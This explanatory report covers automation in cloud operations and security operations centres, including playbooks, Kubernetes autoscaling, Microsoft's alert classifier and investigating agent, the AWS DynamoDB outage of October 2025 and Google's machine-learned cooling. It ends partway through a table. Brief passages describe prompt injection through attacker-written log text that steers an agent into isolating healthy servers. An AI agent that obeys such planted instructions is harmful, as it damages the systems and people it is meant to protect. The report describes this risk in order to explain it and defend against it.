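# AI agents in cloud operations and security operations centers

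## What cloud operations and security teams do, from alert to action

Cloud operations is the work of keeping software running on rented computers. Security operations is the work of finding attackers on an organization's systems and getting them out. People in both fields spend much of their day on alerts, which are automatic notices that something may be wrong. Most turn out to be harmless. For a long time, a person read the alert, looked for the cause and chose the repair, using scripts to automate some of the steps. Companies now also give parts of this job to AI agents, which are systems that choose their own next step and call other programs to carry it out. They usually run on a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. Some agents investigate and repair faults in cloud systems, and others triage security alerts and contain attacks.

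### Who runs what in a cloud

A cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft or Google owns buildings full of computers and rents out their capacity. One physical machine, the host, usually runs many virtual machines, each acting as a separate computer with its own operating system. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS manages the virtualization software that keeps these machines apart, the host's operating system, and everything below them, down to the physical security of the building. The customer manages the operating system inside the virtual machine, including its security updates, along with the applications and the settings of the firewall that AWS supplies. The division of responsibility depends on the service. For example, a customer who rents a ready-made database has no operating system to update, but still decides who may read the data.

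Customers never touch the hardware, so they make every change by sending requests to the provider's software. They create, change and delete cloud resources through a set of interfaces called the control plane, and use existing resources through the data plane. Microsoft's *Azure control plane and data plane* gives the examples of an administrator who creates a virtual machine through the control plane and logs in to it through the data plane, or creates a database through the control plane and queries it through the data plane. An administrator can put a lock on a database so that nobody deletes it, but Microsoft warns that the lock doesn't stop someone from deleting the data inside with ordinary queries.

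The customer's administrators decide who may send which requests. Each person, and each program that acts on its own, has an account that may perform only listed operations on particular resources. A developer might be able to restart one service and read its logs, while a database administrator can also change storage settings. A few accounts can change permissions, and anyone who controls one of these accounts can usually get all the other permissions too.

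Site reliability engineering (SRE) teams keep software services running, which includes diagnosing and repairing outages. The security operations center (SOC) watches for attacks and responds to them. SANS, a security training company, has surveyed SOCs every year for a decade. Its *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) found that the typical SOC has ten full-time staff and that 79% of SOCs run around the clock. The two teams often work separately. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), only 24% of respondents said they fully shared dashboards and workflows with IT operations.

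John Hubbard, writing for SANS, lists a SOC's work as collecting data, detecting threats in it, triaging alerts, investigating those that matter and responding to real threats. Outage work follows much the same order. The response includes a decision, an action and a check that the action worked. A company can automate any one of these and leave the others to people.

### A web service runs out of memory

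Suppose the newest release of an online shop's checkout program reserves memory for each order and never frees it. Memory use rises slowly through the afternoon. When memory runs out, the operating system kills the program and customers see error pages.

Monitoring software detects problems by reading memory use, processor load and error counts from every machine at short intervals. Engineers write rules for when it should raise an alert, such as when memory use stays above 90% for five minutes. A paging program then rings the phone of whoever is on call.

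The on-call engineer triages alerts, sorting real from false and urgent from less urgent. The engineer checks whether customers are already getting errors and whether the problem affects one machine or all of them. If one machine out of forty is short of memory at 3 a.m., the repair may well wait until morning.

Next the engineer investigates, using logs (the records that programs write of what they do), graphs and the list of recent releases. Memory use began to climb minutes after the noon release, which suggests that the release is the cause. A rush of customers would raise memory use in a similar way, so the engineer also checks the number of orders and finds that it has stayed flat.

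Several repairs would now work, but each has a drawback. Restarting the program frees the memory within a minute, but the service will fail again in a few hours. Larger machines delay the failure for longer but cost money. Rolling back to the previous release removes the fault, but also everything else in the new release, which might include a security fix. If the team has a runbook, a written or coded sequence of steps for a known problem, the on-call engineer normally follows it without asking anyone. If a rollback affects other teams, the decision belongs to the service owner or, in a large outage, to an incident commander who coordinates the response.

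The engineer makes the change that repairs the fault, called the remediation, with a deployment tool or through the control plane, and then watches the graphs to verify that it worked. It is easy to stop checking too soon. After a restart, for example, memory use looks healthy at once even if the fault remains, so the engineer needs another hour or two of readings to know whether it is fixed.

### A sign-in from a stolen account

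Suppose an employee types a password into a fake login page, and an attacker uses it to sign in from another country. Nothing breaks, no customer complains, and the only trace is a log entry.

That entry goes to the security information and event management (SIEM) system, which gathers logs from across the organization and raises alerts from them. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), a well-configured SIEM compares incoming logs with a baseline of normal activity and applies rules and filters to them. In this case, a rule matches two sign-ins to one account, forty minutes apart, from cities nine hours apart by air. A SIEM can analyze only the logs it receives. In the Australian agency's example, if an organization forwards logs from ten of its twelve directory servers, the SIEM cannot detect what happens on the other two.

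If the attacker had also got into the employee's laptop, the first warning might have come from endpoint detection and response (EDR), software on each computer that records activity and can block it or disconnect the machine from the network. EDR and similar endpoint tools are the most common trigger for a response. Of the SOC staff Crowley surveyed in 2026, 86% named endpoint alerts as a trigger, 78% named automated SIEM alerts and 77% named reports from users.

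A junior analyst traditionally does the triage and has good reason to suspect a false alarm, because employees travel and some use software that makes them appear to connect from elsewhere. The Australian Cyber Security Centre considers too many false alarms the more common fault in SIEMs, because teams would rather collect too much data than too little. It warns that tired analysts then miss real incidents or respond to them late.

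If the sign-in still looks odd, a more senior analyst investigates what the account did next, such as whether it created a rule that forwards the employee's mail to an outside address. Phoning the employee may settle the question faster than checking any log. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards institute NIST, defines an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets, such as a login, and an adverse event as one with a negative consequence, whatever the cause. A cybersecurity incident is an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardizes the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or systems without lawful authority, or that violates security law or policy. The memory fault in the checkout program is therefore an adverse event but not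 a cybersecurity incident, though operations engineers would call it an incident too, in line with common usage.

The analyst now has to decide how to contain the attack, which means stopping it from spreading. Disabling the account locks out both the attacker and the employee. Most employees would lose a morning of work, but if the account belongs to the payroll program, nobody gets paid. An analyst will often take such a case to the SOC manager or the owner of the affected system, and the attacker can keep reading mail in the meantime.

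Once someone has decided what to do, much of the action can be automated. SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) software runs playbooks, the security team's name for runbooks, across many tools at once. According to the Australian guidance, its actions can include quarantining a system, blocking network traffic and revoking credentials. A playbook for this case might end every open session and reset the password, but miss a separate access key that the attacker had used the account to create for the company's cloud. That key would keep working after the password changed, and someone would have to delete it through the control plane.

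Verification therefore means searching for other footholds before restoring the employee's access, which can take a long time. When NIST wrote its previous guidance in 2012, responders usually recovered within a day or two, but Nelson and colleagues write that recovery now often takes weeks or months.

### Privilege, approval and audit

Descriptions of automation often conflate three questions about an action: whether an account or program is technically able to take it (privilege), whether it must get a person's consent first (approval), and whether anyone examines the record afterwards (audit).

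The answers can differ for the same action. The engineer in the memory example may have an account that can delete the shop's whole order database, but company rules require a colleague's consent first, and a log records every command. Privilege is then wide, approval is strict, and audit is possible if someone reads the log. A nightly script that deletes old temporary files has narrow privilege and needs no approval, and perhaps no one has looked at its output for years.

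Enforcement of approval rules also varies. Some software blocks a command until a second person confirms it. Elsewhere the rule is only written in a handbook, and an account with the necessary privilege can run the command without approval. Only the account's privileges then limit what a mistaken engineer, a thief with the engineer's password or a faulty program can do.

An unreviewed action is one that no person approved individually before it took effect. Many of these are pre-approved, meaning that a person authorized the whole class in advance, for example by switching on a playbook that disables any account after a certain pattern of sign-ins. That person approved the general pattern without seeing the particular case. Ordinary SOAR automation already works this way, without any AI. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cautions that a badly configured platform may mistake normal behaviour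 for an attack and isolate the systems involved, disrupting the service. The extent of the disruption depends on the blast radius, the number of systems or people that a wrong action can harm. The agency advises organizations without an experienced security team or an established SIEM not to adopt SOAR yet.

Audit comes too late to prevent harm, so its value depends on whether people can undo the harm. An analyst can reconnect a wrongly isolated laptop in minutes, but nobody can restore a deleted database that has no backup. Audit also fails if the actor can rewrite the record, and some attackers modify or delete logs to keep their access. Central log collection guards against this only if the accounts being logged can't change the central store.

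A promise that "humans stay in control" of a system could mean that an administrator limited the system's permissions, that an analyst confirms each action, or that a manager reads a weekly summary.

### The arithmetic of alerts

The usual argument for automating this work is that there are too many alerts for the people available. Mathias Fuchs, a SANS instructor, puts numbers to it in the SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026). The paper has a commercial sponsor, TandemTrace, and uses that company's platform as its illustration. Fuchs takes a mid-sized organization with 4,500 alerts a day and allows ten minutes for each:

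4,500 × 10 minutes = 45,000 minutes = 750 hours

750 hours ÷ 8 hours per shift ≈ 94 shifts, every day

Filling those shifts would take about 131 people working five days a week, while Crowley's typical SOC has ten. Fuchs adds that two-thirds of SOC teams cannot keep pace with their alerts and that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. He credits both figures to the SANS 2025 SOC Survey, but Crowley's published report on that survey contains neither, so this report relies on Fuchs's paper for them.

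Other estimates of neglected alerts come from companies that sell products to deal with them. *6 Key Takeaways from the AI in SOC Survey Report* (Kohgadai, 2025) reports that 40% of alerts are not investigated, based on a survey of nearly 300 security staff by Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs. Vectra AI, which sells threat detection, surveyed 1,450 professionals and put the share of alerts left "unaddressed" at 63%, according to Techzine. Both surveys found that a large share of alerts gets no attention, though respondents may not all mean the same thing by "uninvestigated" or "unaddressed".

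The figure of 4,500 alerts is more doubtful. Kohgadai reports an average of 960 a day across all organizations and 3,181 at enterprises with more than 20,000 employees, so Fuchs's mid-sized example would get more alerts than the average enterprise of that size. Vectra's respondents had 2,992 a day in 2025, down from 3,832 the year before. Averages are also misleading here because a few huge organizations pull them up. In Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, the mean is close to 1,000 and the median only about 100.

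At ten minutes each, 100 alerts take about 17 hours, or two shifts, which a team of ten can manage. Ten minutes is enough to dismiss an obvious false alarm but seldom enough to trace what a stolen account has been doing. Prophet Security puts the average thorough investigation at 75 minutes and the median near 45. At 45 minutes each, the same 100 alerts take 75 hours, or more than nine shifts a day. A team of ten has about seven people on duty on an average day, and they have other work to do. So the shortage is real for an ordinary organization only if many of its alerts need a thorough investigation. According to Fuchs's paper, analysts spend 80% to 90% of their time on false positives from traditional SIEM and SOAR tools. If that is even roughly right, better rules would remove much of the work without adding a new decision-maker, although the Australian guidance describes such tuning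 as continuous work for skilled staff, who are scarce.

Speed is a separate argument, and it also applies to small teams with few alerts. Fuchs cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that attackers take an average of 48 minutes to move from their first foothold to other systems, an interval known as "breakout time". In that time, a traditional SOC has to triage the alert, gather context, judge its severity, escalate it and get approval for containment. SecureWorld's *Alert Fatigue Was the Old Problem. Decision Latency Is the New One* cites a Microsoft and Omdia report in which teams use an average of 10.9 separate consoles for this work. If the approver is asleep, 48 minutes can pass before anyone reads the request.

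## How fixed rules and learned models choose an action

Software needs a way to choose what to do if it is to contain an attack without waiting for human approval. Engineers can write rules in advance, train a statistical model on analysts' past decisions, or give a language model tools and let it investigate. Some data-centre operators also use numerical optimization, for instance to control cooling.

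### Playbooks

Microsoft publishes a sample playbook for Sentinel, its SIEM and SOAR product. It deals with an account that an attacker may have taken over, much like the stolen sign-in described earlier. Written out as steps, it runs as follows:

1. If a detection rule creates an incident for a possibly compromised user, start.
2. Open a ticket and post a message in the security team's chat channel.
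3. Email the details to the senior network and security administrators, with two buttons, Block and Ignore.
4. Wait for an answer.
5. If the answer is Block, disable the account and tell the firewall to block the IP address.
6. If the answer is Ignore, close the incident and the ticket.

The input is an incident of a known type, the decision is a simple comparison, and the output is a fixed list of commands. All the judgement comes from the administrators at step 4. A company can also leave that step out, as in another Microsoft example, where someone signs in through Tor, a browser that hides where its user is connecting from. Microsoft's identity software flags the sign-in as suspicious, Sentinel creates an incident, and the playbook blocks the user. None of these steps checks why the person used Tor, so the playbook blocks an employee who wants privacy as well as an attacker.

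Playbooks typically fail by running correctly on a wrong input. To prevent this, the Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests involving lawyers or risk specialists as well as security staff, and also developers, who know how an automated response might affect the company's own software. Rules can also fail silently. If the network has changed since someone wrote a detection query, the query may return nothing, and the team may conclude that nothing happened.

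Playbooks are fast but not always instant. Microsoft says that in its Defender portal, a rule can take up to ten minutes to respond to an alert because one product has to forward the incident to another.

### Control loops

Unlike a playbook, which runs once, a control loop keeps running and correcting. The standard example in cloud operations is Kubernetes, open-source software that runs programs across a group of machines. Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares its control loops to a thermostat. An administrator declares a desired state, such as forty running copies of the checkout program. A small program called a controller compares this with the current state and requests changes until the two match. If a machine running three of the copies fails, the controller starts three more without anyone's approval. Kubernetes uses many simple controllers, each responsible for one kind of resource,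 so that a fault in one doesn't stop the rest.

The number of copies can itself come from a rule. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* gives the formula, in which "ceiling" means rounding up to a whole number:

desired copies = ceiling(current copies × measured load ÷ target load)

If four copies of a program are running at 90% of their processor allowance and the target is 60%, the controller calculates 4 × 90 ÷ 60 = 6 and adds two copies. The same work spread over six copies puts each at 60%.

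By default, the controller repeats this calculation every 15 seconds. Load fluctuates constantly, so the formula alone would keep adding and removing copies, a fault known as flapping. To prevent this, Kubernetes takes no action if the ratio of measured to target load is within 10% of 1. Four copies at 64% have a ratio of about 1.07, so the number stays at four, although the formula gives five. Before removing copies, the controller also uses the highest copy count it calculated in the past five minutes.

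The controller is similarly cautious with missing data. When deciding whether to add copies, it assumes that any copy not reporting is idle. If three of the four copies report 90% and the other reports nothing, the average falls to 67.5%, and the formula gives five copies instead of six. When deciding whether to remove copies, the controller assumes that a copy not reporting is running exactly at the target.

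None of these safeguards identifies why the load is high. Suppose the team running the leaking checkout program had set an autoscaler to hold average memory use at 60%. As the old copies filled up, the controller would start new ones, which would begin almost empty and then fill up too, until it reached the team's maximum number of copies. Because the leak would remain, the autoscaler would only delay the outage and increase the bill.

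### A classifier trained on analysts' decisions

Someone has to foresee a case to write a rule for it. A classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples how to sort new cases into categories, so nobody has to spell out the conditions. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes Guided Response, a classifier that Microsoft launched in its Defender security suite in April 2024. Most of the other Copilot features launched with it used language models, but Guided Response uses random forests, an older method in which hundreds of decision trees vote on the answer.

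The training labels come from customers, whose analysts grade incidents as true positives (real attacks), false positives or benign positives (informational only). Each alert enters the model as a row of data containing the organization, the detection rule that fired, the product, the category, the severity and 67 numerical measurements. The software expands this row into tens of thousands of columns, then compresses them to about forty numbers. Microsoft retrains the models every week and runs them on new incidents every 15 minutes.

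One model predicts the grade. Another suggests one of three containment actions: contain a user, isolate a machine or stop a virtual machine. Rules written by security experts then identify which user or machine to act on.

In Microsoft's own tests, on incidents held back from training in twelve regions, the triage model averaged 0.87 for precision and 0.86 for recall across the three grades. For real attacks, precision is the share of incidents graded as attacks that are attacks, and recall is the share of real attacks that are graded as attacks. In live use, Microsoft shows a grade only if the model is confident enough to be right about 90% of the time, so only 41% of incidents get one. The paper's introduction calls this 41% "recall", but it is not recall in the sense defined above.

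The averages don't show the most serious error, which is dismissing a real attack. In one region's test of 9,160 incidents, analysts had graded 1,149 as real attacks, and the model classified 170 of these as benign and 50 as false alarms. Freitas and Gharib describe this error as rare, at 2.4%, but that is its share of all incidents. The model made this error on 19% of the real attacks. The confidence filter probably removes some of these errors in live use, but the paper doesn't report how many remain.

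The containment model did much better, with an average F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.99, but its test included only alerts on which an analyst had taken one of the three actions. The score therefore shows that the model can predict which action an analyst took, but provides little evidence that it can predict whether to act at all. That question is harder, and analysts take no action on most alerts.

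A classifier tends to fail on cases unlike its training data. Guided Response merges detection rules that have fewer than ten alerts into one generic category, so it learns little about new rules, and it can't respond to an attack that existing detectors have missed. It also learns the analysts' habitual mistakes. Freitas and Gharib wrote in 2024 that full automation is often impractical because it needs very high confidence, such as 99%, to avoid disabling critical systems by mistake. Guided Response therefore leaves the decision to the analyst.

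### An agent that investigates

An agent chooses its steps as it works instead of following a fixed sequence. In the stolen account example, the language model receives the alert and descriptions of the tools it may use, such as a log search. It forms a hypothesis that someone has stolen the password, and perhaps an alternative, that the employee is travelling. It then writes a query, another program runs it, and the results are added to the model's input. A new rule forwarding the employee's mail to an outside address would support the theft hypothesis, while earlier sign-ins from the same city on the company laptop would weaken it. The model revises the hypothesis and queries again until it has enough evidence or uses up its budget. It can then call a tool to disable the account, if it has permission, or recommend that someone else do so. Commercial agents that repair cloud faults generally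 work in a similar loop.

*GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) describes the Dynamic Threat Detection Agent, a later system from the Microsoft team that built Guided Response. The agent searches known incidents for parts of the attack that existing alerts missed. A language model first chooses which logs to search and how far back, and the software combines the results into a timeline. The model then lists possible explanations, including ordinary administrative work, and sets tasks to test them. For each task, it picks out the timeline entries that support or refute the explanation. The agent leaves out the existing alerts at this stage because they might bias the model towards finding an attack. It then plans one more round based on what it found. Finally, it produces a new alert with suggested remedies, but does not act to contain the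 attack.

To test whether the investigation loop helps, Microsoft researchers took ten complex incidents, removed the alerts for one phase of the attack, and had the agent look for the missing activity. They compared this with a simpler version in which the same language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, judged each timeline entry separately. The simpler version had an F1 score of 0.52. The full agent scored 0.78, though it found only about two-thirds of the hidden activity. The loop helped, but the sample was small and Microsoft's own experts did the scoring.

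In live use with an older model, GPT-4.1, customers graded 1,088 of the agent's alerts and judged 80.1% correct. The grades came from 208 of the tens of thousands of organizations that have the agent. Microsoft's review traced most of the false alarms to ambiguous evidence, harmless administrative work that looked like an attack, or unclear customer feedback. The agent therefore typically fails by drawing a plausible but wrong conclusion from genuine records.

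Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, a weakness that playbooks largely lack. An attacker can write some of the text that ends up in logs, such as a file name or an email subject, and may hide instructions for the language model in it. Microsoft says it filters for such attacks and checks the format of every answer, but Freitas and Gharib still count attackers who shape their traces to confuse the model as an unsolved problem.

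### Predictability, coverage, testing and explanation

Given the same inputs and settings, an autoscaler always produces the same number, and a trained random forest always produces the same grade until the next weekly retraining. An agent may give different answers when run again on the same data. When Microsoft ran each of its tests three times on identical data, the F1 scores with GPT-5.4 had a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.10, depending on the phase of the attack. Agents can also be slow. The Microsoft agent takes a median of 28 minutes for a single incident, more than half of the 48 minutes that an average attacker takes to spread, according to CrowdStrike. Collecting and condensing logs takes up most of the agent's time.

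Of the three methods, agents handle new situations best. A playbook covers the cases its author listed, and a classifier covers cases that resemble its training data, but an agent can look for something nobody listed. Microsoft's experts reviewed 1,764 of the agent's alerts and found that 83.7% revealed an attack stage that the original alerts had missed. None of the three methods can find an attack that leaves no trace in the logs.

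Playbooks are the easiest to test. The sample playbook has two branches, and an engineer can try both in an afternoon. Testing a classifier takes a large set of labelled cases, and outsiders can test their own designs on the million graded incidents that Microsoft released with Guided Response. An agent can take so many paths through an investigation that any test covers only a small sample of them. Experts also have to judge the results, which is why Microsoft used only ten incidents. Engineers have to test an agent again when they change its language model, because they cannot be sure beforehand how the change will affect its results. Moving from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4 raised the agent's average F1 score by 0.12.

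The classifier's decisions are probably the hardest to explain afterward. A playbook's log shows which condition was met, but the random forest votes using forty compressed numbers, each a mixture of many columns, that mean little to an analyst. Guided Response partly compensates by showing up to five similar past incidents. An agent explains its decision in plain English and cites log entries that an analyst can check, but a language model's stated reasons may not match the computation that produced its answer.

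### The AWS outage of October 2025

Rules that are each easy to predict can still cause failures when combined. On 19 and 20 October 2025, automated processes at Amazon caused an outage that affected most AWS services in Northern Virginia, AWS's most popular region (InfoQ, 2025). The messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025). AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) attributes the outage to a timing fault in conventional automation and does not mention AI.

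DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through the domain name system (DNS), which translates a name into the numerical addresses of machines. For DynamoDB, those machines are load balancers, which spread requests over many servers. Services of this size keep hundreds of thousands of DNS records in each region and have to update them whenever machines fail or are added, so people couldn't approve each change by hand.

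At AWS, a program called the DNS Planner monitored the load balancers and regularly wrote a new plan listing which ones to use. Three DNS Enactors copied the plans into DNS, working independently so that updates would continue if one failed. Before starting on a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the last one applied. After finishing, it deleted plans much older than the one it had just applied.

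Call two of the Enactors A and B. The record was emptied in four steps:

1. A checked its plan, found it newer than the last one, and began to apply it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner kept producing newer plans. B picked up one of them and quickly applied it everywhere.
3. As B began its clean-up, A reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced B's new plan with its own old one. A's check was by now out of date, so it didn't prevent this.
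4. B's clean-up found that A's plan was many generations old and deleted it.

A's plan was in use at that address, so deleting the plan removed every IP address from the record. From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, nothing could make a new connection to DynamoDB in the region through its public address.

Each program had followed its rules. A later plan couldn't fix the record, because deleting the active plan had left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply any plan, so people had to step in. Engineers identified the DNS fault after 50 minutes, but the failure had damaged internal tools they needed for recovery. They restored the records at 2:25 a.m. Sign-ins to the AWS management console were failing for ordinary user accounts until 1:25 a.m., so many customers could do little about their own systems before then.

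The outage continued after the DNS repair and lasted more than fourteen hours in total. The software that manages AWS's physical servers had lost track of many of them while DynamoDB was unreachable. It now tried to re-register them all at once, but so many were waiting that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers cut the incoming work and restarted the management software on selected machines. Later, an automatic health check marked working load balancers as faulty because the network settings of new machines had not yet arrived. Other automation then took healthy capacity out of service until engineers switched that automation off at 9:36 a.m.

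AWS then disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault. Testing one Enactor at a time would probably not have revealed the problem, which required two Enactors, a long delay and a badly timed clean-up. An agent added to such a system would be another, less predictable program changing the same records.

### Agents that choose from tested runbooks

A common compromise is to let a learned model choose the action and have fixed code carry it out. Guided Response works partly like this, since its model can only suggest one of three actions. An operations team can do the same with an agent by letting it make changes only through a list of tested runbooks, such as "restart the service", "roll back the last release" and "call the on-call engineer".

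The Dynamic Threat Detection Agent applies the same idea to its investigation. At each stage, the language model must answer in a fixed format and, where relevant, choose from a list of allowed values. Ordinary code checks the answer and asks again if it is invalid. After repeated failures, the software drops that part of the investigation or the alert. Freitas and Gharib report that 0.46% of the model's responses failed the format check. Fixed code can thus catch malformed answers with little computation, but customers still rejected one in five alerts, and those alerts had all passed the same checks.

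Restricting an agent to a list of runbooks prevents it from inventing a destructive command or putting the right commands in the wrong order. It also gives engineers a manageable number of procedures to test. But the agent can still choose the wrong runbook, or the right one for the wrong target. For example, it could use a tested runbook to disable the payroll program's account instead of an attacker's. An attacker who can plant text in the logs could also do damage by getting the agent to use an existing runbook to isolate a healthy server.

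Operators can limit some of the remaining risk without improving the agent's judgement. After the October outage, AWS said it would cap how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when health checks fail. A similar cap on a runbook might allow it to isolate five machines an hour before a person has to approve more. This would limit the damage from a mistaken request, whether it came from a rule, a classifier or an agent, but it would also slow the response to a real attack on fifty machines.

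## Machine-learned control of data-centre cooling, scheduling and capacity

In 2018 Google began letting machine-learned software adjust its data centres' cooling plants without a person approving each change. Learned software also sets how much memory many of Google's programs get, and has helped choose which machines they run on. Most of these systems predate language-model agents and work quite differently. Their history shows what Google wanted in place before it let software make individual decisions without human approval.

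### Cooling, from advice to direct control

Servers turn their electricity into heat. Fans blow the hot air across coils of cold water, and the warmed water goes to chillers, which work like large refrigerators, and to cooling towers, which shed heat by evaporation. Operators choose setpoints, which are target values such as a water temperature of 45°F (about 7°C), and simple controllers adjust the pumps, fans and valves to reach them. The combination of setpoints that uses the least electricity is hard to find because running the towers harder increases their electricity use but reduces that of the chillers, and the balance shifts with the weather and the amount of heat.

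The usual measure of a data centre's efficiency is power usage effectiveness (PUE):

PUE = energy used by the whole building ÷ energy used by the computers

A building that uses 120 units of energy to run computers that need 100 has a PUE of 1.2. The other 20 units are overhead, which includes cooling and electrical losses.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first built a system that only recommended settings. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes groups of neural networks trained on records from thousands of sensors. One group predicted future PUE for a given choice of settings. Two others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the software could reject settings that would take the building outside its limits. Managers decided whether to follow each recommendation, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google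 just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

Google reported that cooling used 40% less energy in a live test at one site, and that overhead fell by 15%. Both figures cover only part of the building's energy use, so the saving on the total is smaller. In the example above, a 15% cut would reduce the overhead from 20 units to 17 and the total from 120 to 117, a saving of 2.5%. The published evidence is a graph of one typical test day, which shows PUE dropping when the recommendations were switched on and rising again when they were switched off.

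The operators found the advice useful but told DeepMind that carrying it out took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether the software could get similar savings without them. Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*, describe the result, which repeats the following steps every five minutes:

1. Collect a snapshot of readings from thousands of sensors.
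2. Predict how different combinations of settings would affect future energy use.
3. Discard any settings that the software is not confident about, or that break the operators' list of safety limits.
4. Send the settings with the lowest predicted energy use to the data centre.
5. Check them again, using the local control system's own limits, and then apply them.

Operators can switch off AI control at any moment, and the system then goes back to its ordinary rules. Google also kept the software within a narrower range of settings than the equipment allows, giving up some savings for safety.

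Google says the energy needed for each unit of cooling was 12% lower than before AI control when direct control began, and about 30% lower nine months later. These figures aren't comparable with the 40% from 2016, which came from switching the software's advice on and off at a single site. Comparing a plant with its own past is also a weak test, because weather and computing load change. One operator said the software used cold winters to make colder water than usual, so the season affects how much it can save.

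### Trials against ordinary controllers

Two later papers describe the comparison in more detail. The first, *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018), reports how Google researchers controlled the fans and water valves on the server floor of a large data centre. In model-predictive control, software uses a model to plan a series of settings, applies only the first, and then plans again with fresh readings, in this case every 30 seconds.

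To learn how the data-centre floor responded to its controls, the software varied the fans and valves at random for three hours. The researchers kept each control within a range that past operation had shown to be safe and limited how far it could move in one step. The software learned more from these three hours than from a week of records from normal operation, because the ordinary controllers had kept conditions so steady that the records showed little about the effect of changing a setting. A model trained on the week of records ran the floor at about 7% higher cost than one trained on the three hours of data.

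Lazic and colleagues then compared one day of the new controller with a week of the old controllers. With the same targets, the new controller cost 6% less to run. When it directly controlled the temperature of the air reaching the servers, which the old controllers didn't do, it cost about 9% less. The old controllers were cheaper when the cooling water was cold and the servers were lightly loaded. One day is too short to establish a yearly saving, and the researchers call for longer experiments.

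*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports a fairer test, though not in data centres. The software controlled the chillers of a university campus and of a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. It ran on alternate days with a conventional controller for three months at each site. The researchers left out the first two hours after every handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The software used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less at the complex. Trane, which supplied the conventional controller, had tuned it beforehand, so the baseline was probably better than in most buildings. Savings were smaller in hot weather, when the equipment runs near its maximum and there is little to optimize. The researchers worked for DeepMind, Google and Trane, and two sites over one change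 of season are a small sample.

In reinforcement learning, software improves by acting and observing the results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count Google's data-centre system as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning because there is no public primary source. However, Luo and colleagues describe their core algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres, and they explain it in far more detail than Google's announcements do.

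Every five minutes, the software generates about 100,000 combinations of up to twelve settings, within 59 limits on the settings themselves. Ten neural networks predict the energy use of each combination and whether it will break any of 24 limits on the resulting conditions, such as water temperature. The more the networks disagree about a combination, the further its predicted conditions must stay from the limits. From the combinations that pass, the software normally picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for disagreement. In 5% of cases, it tries a promising combination whose predictions are uncertain, to learn from the result.

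The first networks learned to predict energy use from conditions such as the weather and ignored the controller's settings, because the conventional controller had seldom varied them. Ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal this serious fault. The researchers found it by testing the networks on questions with known answers, such as that one chiller should use less energy than two at low load. They eventually trained only on data collected while the software was in control, although they had about ten times as much from the conventional controller.

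Writing the limits was also difficult. Building managers could recognize when something was wrong, but they had never had to list every rule in advance. Some rules conflicted and left no permitted setting. Others were so tight that the conventional controller broke them too. The sensors could also be wrong. One chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the main sensor, so the software set that chiller to 47°F to get 45°F, the highest value allowed, at the main sensor. Luo and colleagues count this as a clever correction. But if the main sensor had been the faulty one, the same method would have delivered water at the wrong temperature while passing every check.

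The conventional controller had control by default, and the software could take over only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the conventional controller automatically if the software exceeded a limit by more than a tolerated amount or found no permitted setting, and staff could also restore it manually. After a manual shutdown, Trane had to flip the switch again before the software could resume.

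### Setting memory limits at Google

Google runs its internal programs with a scheduler called Borg, which divides each job into tasks and places them on machines in a cluster, typically of about 10,000 machines. Each task has a limit on the memory and processor time it can normally use. A task with too little memory may be killed before it finishes, while one with too much keeps other tasks off the machine. Engineers worry more about their tasks being killed, so they tend to request higher limits than the tasks need.

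Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues (2020), in *Autopilot*, describe the software that Google built to set these limits. It can also change the number of tasks, much like the Kubernetes autoscaler described earlier. Its simpler method looks at past use, giving less weight to older readings, and adds a safety margin. For memory, a reading loses half its weight every 48 hours. The more advanced method considers every possible limit and calculates a cost for each:

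cost = (A × readings above the limit) + (B × readings below the limit) + a penalty if the limit changes

Engineers choose the weights A and B to reflect the cost of running short and the cost of idle machines. For example, a task might have 95 readings of 3 GB and five of 6 GB. If A is 10, B is 1 and the penalty is left out, the weighted total is 50 for a limit of 3 GB and 95 for a limit of 6 GB, so the method picks 3 GB. If A is 30, the total for 3 GB rises to 150 and the method picks 6 GB. Autopilot runs many versions of this calculation, which discount old readings at different rates and add different margins. For each job, it uses the version that would have produced the lowest total in the past.

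Unlike most learning systems, Autopilot can calculate how well any other memory limit would have worked without trying it, once it has recorded how much memory a task used. The main exception is when the limit was too low and the task was killed, because there is then no record of how much memory it would have used.

Rzadca and colleagues compared samples of 5,000 jobs for each method over a month. Borg kills a task as soon as it exceeds a hard limit, but kills one that exceeds a soft limit only if the machine is running short of memory. The last column counts days on which a job lost at least five tasks or a seventh of its tasks, whichever was greater.

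| How the memory limit is set | Reserved memory left unused | Days of serious memory failure |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, hard limit | 60% | 807 |
| By hand, soft limit | 46% | 994 |
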